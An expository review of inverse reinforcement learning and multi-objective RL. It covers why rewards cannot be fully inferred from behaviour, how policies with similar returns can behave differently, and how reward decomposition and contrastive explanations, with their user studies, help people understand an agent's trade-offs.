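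In the firefighter scenario with 400 states and five actions, a reward for each action in each state consists of 2,000 numbers. Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely the firefighter is to take each action in each state, and also knows the transitions, the discount factor and the kind of noise in the firefighter's choices. The five probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the observer has only four independent numbers per state, or 1,600 in total. This leaves 400 numbers the observer can't determine, which are the potentials, one for each state.

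Rawat and Rust give an extreme example for agents whose choices follow a standard noise model, in which better actions are more likely. We can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the robot turns right in 90% of runs, turning right has a reward of −0.11 and turning left has a reward of −2.30. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what different kinds of data leave undetermined about an agent's reward function, even when the data is unlimited. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best, so the others could be slightly worse or disastrous. An agent with the standard kind of noise reveals more, because it takes an action less often the worse it is. Even then, two reward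 functions cannot be told apart from its behaviour if they differ only by potential shaping or by how they divide reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same.

Suppose braking on a wet road stops the robot safely 90% of the time and makes it skid 10% of the time. If stopping earns 0 and skidding earns −10, braking earns −1 on average. It also earns −1 on average if stopping earns −2 and skidding earns +8. The robot behaves the same way under both rewards, although the first penalises skids and the second encourages them. This ambiguity arises only if a reward can depend on the next state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' alignment scores can depend on it, but the rewards in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* can't.

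### Agents that make mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent turns its values into behaviour either perfectly or with a known kind of noise, but we don't know how people turn their values into behaviour. An operator who picks Policy A may care little about safety, or may underestimate the danger of driving fast. Suppose the operator believes A scores (10, 3) instead of (10, 0), and puts a weight of 0.55 on punctuality. A then appears to score 6.85 against C's 6.65, so the operator picks A. An observer who assumes the operator's beliefs are correct will infer a weight above 0.71.

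An observer's mistake about the available options has a similar effect. If the operator could choose only between A and D, picking A shows only that the weight is above 0.5, but an observer who thinks C was available will again infer a weight above 0.71. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and co-authors showing that such errors can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

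Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever process turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that leads from one to the other, namely the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. All of the following therefore fit C:

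- Punctuality and safety matter equally, and the planner finds the best policy.
- Nothing matters, and the planner produces C regardless.
- The only thing that matters is to do what C does at each step, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Punctuality and safety are both bad, and the planner picks the worst policy by that standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help us pick out the first explanation, the sensible one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward. A program that outputs the sensible pair needs only a few more instructions to run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy, and a few more to turn the policy into the second or third explanation. Neither can therefore be much more complex than the first. The fourth differs from the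 first only by two minus signs. The paper also conjectures that an accurate account of a real person would be *more* complex than the contrived ones, because it has to record the size of every bias. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

We can rule out the fourth explanation by assuming that people's choices serve their values more often than they frustrate them, but this assumption does not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about each other's motives. The assumption is also too weak to settle whether the operator who picked A undervalues safety or misjudges it.

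More realistic models of human error can help. Some allow for attitudes to risk, or for people's tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate report that more accurate models reduced the errors in the inferred rewards in experiments by Chan and co-authors, but they do not expect anyone to find a completely accurate model, except possibly in very narrow domains.

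Rawat and Rust describe a study that used professional tennis players' serves to infer their beliefs rather than their values. Servers presumably want to win the game, so the researchers could treat the reward as known and infer what the servers believed about where to aim. To infer people's values in the same way, we would have to know their beliefs.

### What narrows the range, and at what price

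Researchers can ask people to compare trajectories instead of observing their choices. The comparisons can include poor trajectories that nobody would choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* warns that a reward learned from behaviour alone may separate the best behaviour from the rest but fail to rank the rest. In the robot example, suppose someone's favourite policy is C, so their weight on punctuality is between 0.38 and 0.71. Their preference between A and D shows whether that weight is above or below 0.5. Although E is dominated, comparing it with A divides the range again at 0.42, and comparing it with D divides it at 0.63.

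Inconsistent answers can reveal still more. Suppose the probability that someone prefers one policy to another is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where d is the difference between the policies' weighted sums. We would then expect these answers:

| Weight on punctuality | Prefers C to A | Prefers C to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 98% |

C is chosen more often in every comparison, but the weight can be inferred from the percentages. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more fully than error-free ones do, but they stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For example, someone who always prefers C but answers 36% of the questions at random would also choose it 82% of the time in both comparisons, whatever their weight within the range.

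*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two trajectories are incomparable. A refusal to choose between a fast run and a safe one shows where the objectives conflict, though researchers often discard such cases. In the paper's model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the two trajectories' returns and on how spread out those differences are. With three objectives, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread, so the model gives them the same probabilities, even though one trajectory dominates the other in the first case and the objectives conflict in the second. Replacing each entry of every return vector with twice the vector's average minus that entry produces new rewards that fit all the answers equally well but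 can have different Pareto-optimal policies.

With two objectives, this transformation swaps them, so we cannot tell from the answers which of the two learned rewards represents safety. Overall preferences have the same problem under a weighted sum, because swapping two rewards along with their weights leaves every total unchanged. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* solves this by asking each person which trajectory is better overall and which is better on each value. For two values, this means three judgements per pair of trajectories instead of one. People must also be able to judge a trajectory's safety without being influenced by its punctuality, which may be difficult.

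A second environment can expose a wrong reward. Suppose the council closes the market square, and the left turn past the school now leads straight to the customer. Turning left totals −2 under the true rewards and +2 under the shaped rewards, while turning right totals −1 under both. If the robot still turns right, we can reject the shaped rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that for agents with a certain kind of noise, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Behaviour under two different discount factors can also determine it up to a constant. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can choose any transitions can learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible from a small number of experiments.

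Such experiments are often impractical. Researchers cannot set fire to another block of flats to learn about a firefighter's priorities, and a simulated fire may not bring out the same ones. There are also limits that no number of experiments can overcome. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for states that include something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A reward for rain has no effect on what the robot does, so the robot's behaviour cannot reveal it. This gap is harmless as long as the robot cannot influence the weather, but an agent's mistakes cause more trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing an imperfect agent in many tasks need not resolve the ambiguity. For example, an operator who underestimates the danger of speed may do so in every town.

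An observer who cannot experiment can add assumptions instead. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, which would supply the 400 missing numbers in the firefighter scenario. For example, we might assume that updating the knowledge always earns 0. This assumption would be false, because with equal weights the scenario's scores give this action 0.25 whenever it is useful. Rawat and Rust warn that the inferred rewards would then be wrong but still fit the behaviour perfectly.

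### Is it enough to predict behaviour?

Arguably, the true weights don't matter for prediction, because any reward that fits is good enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that may never recover an expert's reward, but finds a policy that performs almost as well as the expert under it. This works because the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, so a policy that matches C's totals of 8 and 5 scores the same as C under any weights, even if it behaves differently along the way. Large systems can also be useful without revealing anyone's values. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

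Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most kinds of data they study are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons between trajectories are an exception, because they give only the order of the trajectories, and decisions under risk also depend on how much better one trajectory is than another.

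The reply fails when the environment changes. Once the square closes, a robot planning with the shaped rewards turns left and drives past the school. If the wet road freezes and braking causes a skid half the time, braking earns −5 on average under the true rewards but +3 under the altered ones. Suppose rewards can depend on the next state, and the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's possible results. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment.

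Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study changes of environment, for example when a system learns from drivers on a test track and then has to drive in a city. Their method makes the new policy less sensitive to estimation errors from the first environment, and they test it in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But the method still needs an assumption that picks out one reward from all those that fit the observed behaviour, such as an assumed average reward for some reference policy in each state. Better estimation will not correct that assumption if it is wrong.

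Skalse and Abate note that inferred preferences need not be the true ones if the aim is to imitate someone, but must be as faithful as possible if the aim is to understand them. Someone who tells a town council that safety gets 60% of the weight is claiming to understand the preferences behind the behaviour, and that claim can be false even if it correctly predicts every delivery in the town.

The observer can still make some reliable predictions by keeping the whole range of weights. Suppose the robot moves to a district where the possible return vectors are (9, 2) and (8.5, 5). The second scores higher for every weight on punctuality between 0.38 and 0.71, so the observer can predict the robot's choice without knowing the exact weight. If the options are instead (9, 2) and (6, 6), the prediction depends on where in the range the weight lies. Rawat and Rust cite similar results in economics,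 where some predictions about a changed environment hold for every reward that fits the data. A company that wants to explain C truthfully should therefore give the council the range instead of a single weight.

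## Differences in behaviour that return vectors hide

The council can learn from a range of weights how the robot trades punctuality against safety, but not where the robot goes. Suppose the engineers find another policy, F, with a return vector of (7.9, 5.1). Policy C, at (8, 5), follows the main road. F cuts through the cemetery, where the paths are a little slower but have fewer pedestrians. Neither policy dominates the other, and they tie when punctuality has exactly half the weight. Lowering that weight from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore moves the robot from the main road to the cemetery. Someone who knew only the return vectors would think F was a slightly more careful version of C.

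### Why similar returns allow different behaviour

A policy's total on objective i adds up the rewards for everything the policy does:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, R_i(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action a in state s in an average run, with later steps discounted. If these frequencies change in a way that doesn't affect the rewards, or whose effects cancel out in the sum, the return vector stays the same. In the firefighter scenario, a policy consists of 1,600 independent probabilities but its return vector has only two numbers, so many such changes are possible.

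Policies on the Pareto front have less room to behave differently while earning the same returns, because most changes to a Pareto-optimal policy lower its return on at least one objective. But the loss can be tiny, and some changes cause none. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that when one objective has several optimal policies, they typically visit different states or take different actions.

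Neighbouring policies on the front can choose the same action in almost every state and still behave very differently. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that, when policies can randomise and a run may start in any state, two neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to policies that differ in a single state. If that state is the robot's depot, and one policy turns left at the gate where the other turns right, every delivery from the depot takes a different route under the two policies.

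### Grouping policies by returns and behaviour

Finding pairs like C and F automatically requires a *behaviour space*, which represents policies by what they do, and a way to measure distances in it. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) built such a space for users who have to choose from a long list of policies. Their example is two water-management policies with similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster.

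Their method describes each policy by five states. It runs the policy 50 times and scores every state along the way by

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The score is high wherever a wrong choice would be costly. This rule comes from Highlights, an algorithm that makes short summary videos of agents. The numbers that describe the five highest-scoring states form a table, and the distance between two policies is the distance between their tables.

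The method then sorts the policies into groups that should be compact and well separated in both spaces. A grouping that is good for returns may be poor for behaviour, so an evolutionary algorithm looks for a range of groupings that trade one off against the other, and the user picks one. Osika and colleagues compared this with k-medoids, a standard method that they applied to one space at a time. Their yardstick, hypervolume, measures how much of the range of possible quality scores a method's groupings dominate, with a maximum of 4:

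| Environment | Joint clustering | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

Only the lunar lander shows a large gain. The joint method also uses hypervolume to decide which groupings to keep, so the comparison favours it somewhat. A high score also doesn't show that the groupings help anyone choose.

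In the highway case, a simulated car is trained to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right-hand side. All 12 trained policies avoided collisions well, so the trade-off was between speed and keeping right. When Osika and colleagues grouped the policies once by returns and once by behaviour, the agreement between the two groupings was mostly about what chance would predict.

Three of the 12 policies were fast and had similar returns. In the summary videos, two of them overtook readily, while the third always stayed well behind the car in front, which Osika and colleagues say can be dangerous in real traffic. Their compromise grouping put all three together. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical users only one representative policy per group, but a user who saw one of the first two would not learn that the third behaves differently.

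The five states can also miss a difference between policies. Suppose the robot can only go left or right at the depot gate, and both lead to nearly the same returns. The gate then scores close to zero and is left off the list, even though C and F go different ways there. The table also doesn't record the actions taken in each state, so two policies with the same five states would have a distance of zero even if they acted differently in those states.

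### Comparing neighbours on the front

In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) instead describe behaviour without using rewards. They test this approach on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine moves through a grid one square at a time until it reaches a treasure. The two objectives are to reach a valuable treasure and to keep the trip short.

In the Left–Right version, the treasures lie on both sides of the submarine's starting point, and some trips to the left earn nearly the same returns as trips to the right. In the Smooth version, the submarine starts in the top left corner and the treasures lie along a descending curve, so each step along the Pareto front means going a little further for a little more treasure.

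The method records 50 trajectories for each policy and passes them through an encoder, a neural network that turns each trajectory into three numbers. The average over the 50 is the policy's position in behaviour space. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert designed the encoder to sort demonstrations from people with different aims. It learns from states and actions, without rewards or labels. During training, each trajectory goes through the network twice, with different parts switched off at random. Training pulls the two outputs together and pushes them away from the outputs for other trajectories. It also pulls the output for each trajectory towards the outputs for shorter segments of it.

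The encoder's training doesn't specify which *different* trajectories are similar. They end up close together only because the network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so what counts as "similar behaviour" depends on the network. For the submarine, the encoder agreed almost perfectly with a simple count of net moves to the right and moves down on which policies are neighbours.

Two scores, which researchers originally developed to judge how well a flat map preserves high-dimensional data, then compare behaviour space with the front. *Continuity* is high if policies with similar returns also behave similarly. *Trustworthiness* is high if policies that behave similarly also have similar returns. For N policies with k neighbours each, continuity is

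$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \big(r_i(j) - k\big).$$

The inner sum covers every policy j that is among i's k nearest neighbours on the front but not among i's k nearest in behaviour. The rank $r_i(j)$ is j's place when we sort the other policies by how similar their behaviour is to i's. Trustworthiness uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped.

For example, take four policies, two of which go left and two right:

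| Policy | Position on the front | Position in behaviour space |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 (left) |
| Q | 1 | 10 (right) |
| R | 10 | 1 (left) |
| S | 11 | 11 (right) |

Let k = 1. P's nearest neighbour on the front is Q, but Q is second closest to P in behaviour, which adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum. The other three policies add 2, 2 and 1. Continuity is therefore 1 − (2 × 6)/16 = 0.25. If returns and behaviour were unrelated, the score would average about 0.5.

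Mone and colleagues use k = 2. They apply the method to both submarine tasks and to two simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which should run fast with little effort, and Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward, jump high and use little effort. These are their average scores over five training runs of the encoder:

| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Left–Right | 0.51 | 0.47 |
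| Smooth | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (80 policies) | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper (160 policies) | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the Left–Right task, the order of policies along the Pareto front is about as informative about their behaviour as a random order. In the other three tasks, policies with similar returns usually behave similarly.

### High scores and misleading pairs

A high score doesn't rule out individual pairs like C and F. Continuity falls by only 0.003 when one of the 160 Hopper policies has a neighbour on the front that behaves less like it than any other policy does, so a score of 0.951 could include about fifteen such cases. Both scores also depend only on ranks, so two policies can be each other's nearest neighbours in both spaces and still behave very differently if all the other policies are further away.

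Mone and colleagues plot the distances between policies on the front. They start at one end and repeatedly move to the nearest unvisited policy. Each step adds one point to the plot, with the distance in returns on the horizontal axis and the distance in behaviour on the vertical axis. Pairs in the upper left deserve a closer look because they have similar returns but dissimilar behaviour. In the Left–Right task, the first two policies on the front are such a pair, while the second and third differ most in returns and least in behaviour.

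The paper calls the general phenomenon *objective–behaviour misalignment*. It occurs when policies have different neighbours in the two spaces and the ratio of behaviour distance to return distance varies greatly between pairs of policies. The definition sets no threshold for "greatly", so misalignment is a matter of degree.

For Hopper, policies 50 and 51 stand out in the plot. In videos of five runs of each, policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stays upright and moves more smoothly. Policies 83 and 84 are also neighbours, but 83 makes aggressive jumps and often loses its balance, while 84 makes smaller movements that preserve it. For HalfCheetah, the pair most suspected of behaving differently, policies 12 and 13, looked much the same to the human eye.

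The plot shows only 159 of the 12,720 possible pairs of Hopper policies, and with three objectives a policy can have close neighbours that the chain of steps skips. Distances in returns also depend on the units of the rewards, as weights do. Because the encoder's output is an average, a submarine that goes left in half its runs and right in the other half could look like one that goes straight down.

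The choice of encoder also matters. In the Smooth task, all neighbouring pairs should be equally far apart in behaviour, but the encoder put them between 0.2 and 0.55 apart. Two simpler encoders reached broadly similar scores on the robots, but their distance plots were much less stable. That is a serious weakness, because people use the plot to decide which pairs to inspect.

Differences in rare situations are even harder to detect. If two policies differ only in a state that comes up once in a thousand runs, 50 runs have about a 5% chance of including it. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves that in some constructed cases an auditor must check nearly every place where such a difference could occur.

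### Can people see the differences?

Only the paper's own authors judged the Hopper videos, and they knew which pairs the plot had flagged. Their descriptions of policy 50 also differ, since the main text describes it as lunging with its torso, whereas the appendix describes "a rigid posture" with a straight body. A stronger test would show outsiders a mixture of flagged and unflagged pairs and ask them which ones differ.

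Osika and colleagues called user studies "a critical next step" in 2024, but no such study of either method seems to have appeared since. The nearest evidence comes from *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021), which used agents that each have a single reward. Its 74 participants had to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. Participants who watched a separate Highlights video of each agent often chose wrongly. Those who instead saw both agents in situations where the two would act differently did significantly better in all three comparisons.

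In a second study, 45 people judged which of two highway drivers showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Side-by-side videos worked significantly better than separate ones in only one comparison, mostly because the separate video of one driver happened to be misleading. The studies suggest that flagged pairs should be shown side by side, but they don't show that people then choose a policy that suits them better.

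### A missing value or a harmless difference?

Mone and colleagues use a naval scenario to show how their method could reveal a missing objective. In this scenario, the submarine belongs to a navy and the left side of the map turns out to be hostile territory. The Pareto front does not show that some policies enter that territory. The plot highlights a pair of policies that go in opposite directions, and an analyst who inspects them realises that the objectives don't include avoiding hostile territory. If the two sides were equally safe, the plot would highlight the same pair, but the difference would be harmless. Mone and colleagues stress that their method cannot distinguish these cases, because whether the difference matters depends on what the people concerned care about.

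A flagged pair is a good basis for asking residents which policy they prefer. C and F differ by 0.1 on each objective, so their weighted sums differ by at most 0.1, whatever the weights. If residents watch both and strongly prefer C, punctuality and safety, as the rewards measure them, are unlikely to be the reason. The residents may care about something the objectives leave out, such as peace for mourners. They may think the safety reward is wrong, perhaps because it counts collisions but ignores people who have to jump aside. Or, as in the water-management example, they may object to rare disasters that the averages hide.

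Each of these problems needs a different fix. A designer could add mourners' peace as a third objective, although adding objectives tends to leave more policies undominated. A faulty safety reward needs better grounding, and handling a risk of disaster requires comparing whole distributions of returns. Mone and colleagues would ideally make the forbidden zone an objective too, but it fits better as a limit on the allowed policies, like the delivery robot's duty not to trespass.

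If the residents don't mind either route, the difference is harmless to them, though it may matter to the mourners. People can also disagree about which policy is at fault. Osika and colleagues worried about the car that kept a long distance from the one in front, which many drivers would call good practice.

Some differences in behaviour reflect skill rather than priorities. Hopper policy 83 may fall because its weights favour bold jumps or because it needs more training. If more training stops the falls without lowering any of its returns, the falls were due to a lack of skill. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) presents a method for automatically separating differences in skill from differences in priorities, and tests it on simulated cars that merge into traffic either cautiously or aggressively.

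An analyst who knows that a value is missing still has to write a reward for it. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55% of the participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than chance at picking the ones that would improve a policy. Most did better when given a score that measured how well each reward matched the intended behaviour.

The list of values can be incomplete even if the plot shows no suspicious pairs. The method compares Pareto-optimal policies only with each other, so it cannot reveal a fault that they all share. Suppose again that E is the only policy that keeps the robot away from the hospice at night. C dominates E, so the comparison leaves E out, and the robot drives past the hospice under every remaining policy. To notice the problem, the engineers would have to also include some dominated policies.

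## Methods that explain how a policy trades values off

Videos can show that policies C and F send the robot along different roads, but not what the robot gains or loses in punctuality and safety on each road. Several methods are meant to connect a policy's choices to its objectives. They differ in whether the objectives are values that people would recognise, and in whether the explanation describes the policy in use or an approximation of it.

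### Separate scores for each value

Many agents choose the action with the highest expected return $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, also called its Q-value. If the agent maximises a weighted sum of rewards, the Q-value is a weighted sum too:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

*Reward decomposition* keeps the terms of the reward separate, so people can compare two actions value by value. Earlier researchers had mostly used it to speed up learning. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed it as a method of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

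Take the firefighter who has prepared the equipment, updated the knowledge and contained the fire once. The fire is now low, and the choice is between containing it again and suppressing it aggressively. Four rescues follow either way. With equal weights and no discounting, the scores are:

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Suppress | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.55 |
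| Difference | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.05 |

The last column shows only that suppression is slightly better. The other columns show that it is better because it gains more in proximity than it loses in professionalism.

Researchers usually show such scores as bars, and the heights of the bars can mislead. For suppression, professionalism has the taller bar (4.6 versus 4.5), although it counts against that action. Most of the height of both bars comes from the four rescues, which happen whatever the firefighter does now. Potential shaping also changes the heights, but it shifts a value's bars for all actions in a state by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same. These differences, rather than the heights, therefore explain a choice.

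With ten values, a list of differences becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a *minimum sufficient explanation*, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action gains 5 on safety, 2 on fairness and 1 on quiet but loses 4 on punctuality, safety alone explains the choice, because 5 exceeds 4.

One can also split each score up over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) shows when an agent expects each kind of reward. The careful firefighter's proximity total of 3.8 would become −0.1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and then four 1s. A fire chief could see that the rescues come last, which a single discounted number doesn't show.

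Operators can use the separate scores to change behaviour as well as to explain it. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each score by a weight that can be changed after training. If the weight on professionalism rises to 0.7, containment scores 4.62 and suppression 4.57, so the firefighter contains the fire. But the stored scores were computed on the assumption that all later actions follow the old policy. If a choice affects which options are available later, the adjusted agent may do worse than one trained with the new weights.

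### Right about the choice, wrong about the future

Reward decomposition has an advantage over explanations computed after training because it displays the scores the agent actually adds up when it picks the action with the highest sum. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that seem to matter most but may misrepresent how the agent decides.

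Even so, the scores may be poor predictions of what the policy will earn. In Septon and colleagues' agents, one neural network has a separate output branch for each reward, and each branch learns individually. Suppose each branch learns to predict its reward as if the agent will do whatever is best for that reward from the next step on. In the earlier example with two stops, the robot could hurry at each stop, earning (4, 0) for punctuality and safety, or take care, earning (0, 4). If it hurries at the first stop, the punctuality branch predicts 8, as if the robot will hurry again, and the safety branch predicts 4, as if it will then take care, but no policy earns (8, 4). The remedy is to train every branch on the action that the whole agent would take next, as in *Strategy Masking*'s version of the standard learning algorithm.

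Another mismatch appeared in a simple strategy game that Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their agent sometimes acted at random during training, which led it to attack its own side. Its scores therefore included large future losses from harming friends, even for attacks on enemies. After training, the random actions stopped and the agent attacked friends only when it had no other option, but its scores still included those losses. The bars correctly showed what drove the agent's choices but overstated the harm it would later do to friends.

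In *actor-critic* agents, one component chooses the actions and another estimates their value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to many such agents, mainly to help designers find out why training goes wrong. The link between the separate estimates and the agent's actions is looser here, because the component that acts may not follow the estimates exactly.

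These methods do not turn a reward into a human value. A bar labelled "safety" represents safety only to the extent that the underlying reward measures it, and the experiments with users had labels such as "change lanes" and "eat a power pill", which describe actions rather than values.

### What people learn from the bars

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. At each of 14 points in the strategy game, the agent had to attack one of four targets. Participants predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice, with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

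People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who did not. In direct comparisons, though, only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that got no explanation. Only eight participants noticed the agent's exaggerated expectation of harming its friends, and all eight had seen the bars.

No group's predictions clearly improved over the 14 rounds. At three points, the people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those with none predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. The longer account of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the combination put a disproportionate mental load on people. Describing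 an agent's aims and predicting its next action are evidently different skills, and the bars helped more with describing.

Septon and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. In one experiment, 127 participants judged simulated drivers with rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. In the other, 159 participants judged agents that played Pacman. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. In both experiments, participants who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who saw only videos. They were no more confident or satisfied than people who had watched Highlights videos, so a designer who relied on users' ratings would have missed the benefit.

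The correct answers are harder to determine. A normal pill in Pacman earned 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but an agent trained on the plain sum of these rewards concentrated on pills because the maze contains so many. Septon and colleagues therefore worked out each Pacman agent's priorities by watching its games and inspecting its Q-values. The bars also show Q-values, so participants who saw them had some of the evidence used to set the correct answers. In the driving experiment, they based the correct answers on the sizes of the rewards. This avoids the problem but assumes that a larger reward means a higher priority, which may not be true, as the Pacman agent shows.

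The Pacman participants also saw bars only for the action that the agent chose. A tall bar for pills means that the agent expects to eat many pills, but if it would eat just as many after any other move, pills do not explain its choice. The study therefore measured whether people can recognise what an agent mostly pursues, which is useful to know about a policy but differs from understanding a trade-off.

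### Comparing a policy with its alternatives

A trade-off is easier to see when the explanation includes the options the policy gives up. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) applies this idea to whole policies rather than single actions. In its example, a robot crosses a building, and the planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas.

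For each objective, the method searches for a Pareto-optimal policy that improves on the chosen one by at least a set amount. If several do, it selects the one that does best on the remaining objectives. The search covers only deterministic policies because they are easier to describe. A template turns the comparison into a sentence that gives the gain and the loss and states that the gain is not worth the loss. If no policy improves on an objective, the explanation is that the chosen policy is already the best available on it.

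Suppose the delivery robot's operator uses equal weights and therefore gets C, and that A to E are the only policies. The method would produce these comparisons:

| Required improvement | Alternative | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point of punctuality | A | 2 punctuality | 5 safety |
| 1 point of safety | B | 1 safety | 4 punctuality |
| 2 points of safety | D | 5 safety | 8 punctuality |

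Each rejected alternative limits the weights that could explain the choice. The comparisons with A and D show the full range of punctuality weights that fit C, from 5/13 to 5/7, without asking anyone to think about weights. The comparison with B does not narrow that range. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that an alternative too similar to the chosen policy may not help users understand the trade-off. They suggest asking for a larger improvement, but as a target rather than a strict requirement, so that the method can still return an alternative when no policy reaches it.

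The explanation is faithful in a fairly strong sense, since the planner used the same weights to choose the policy. But it depends on the planner's model of the building, so if the model underestimates collisions, every comparison will too. The planner also may not have evaluated the alternatives until someone asked for an explanation, so the template's "I decided not to do that" is best read as a statement about the weights rather than a record of deliberation.

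This approach comes closer to the language of values than reward bars usually do. Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish things that can be counted (collisions), things measured in a standard unit (time in minutes) and things that are neither (intrusiveness). A total intrusiveness of 7 would mean nothing to most people, so the explanation instead gives the number of places where the robot is "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive". Most human values, like intrusiveness, can't be counted and have no standard unit. A fire chief would learn more from "everyone is out and nobody is hurt" than from a proximity score of 3.8.

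#### Evidence from users

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept the answers of 99. Each participant received a set of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best one available at those prices. The plan was the best one in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half of the participants also saw the contrastive explanation.

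The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. This does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies the following chances of a correct answer:

| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 68% | 89% |
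| Different from the user's | 44% | 75% |

The second row matters more for safety. Without an explanation, people accepted a plan that did not fit their priorities more often than they rejected it, and they were about as confident as when the plan did fit. With the explanation, people rejected many more of the plans that did not fit, but they still accepted roughly a quarter of them.

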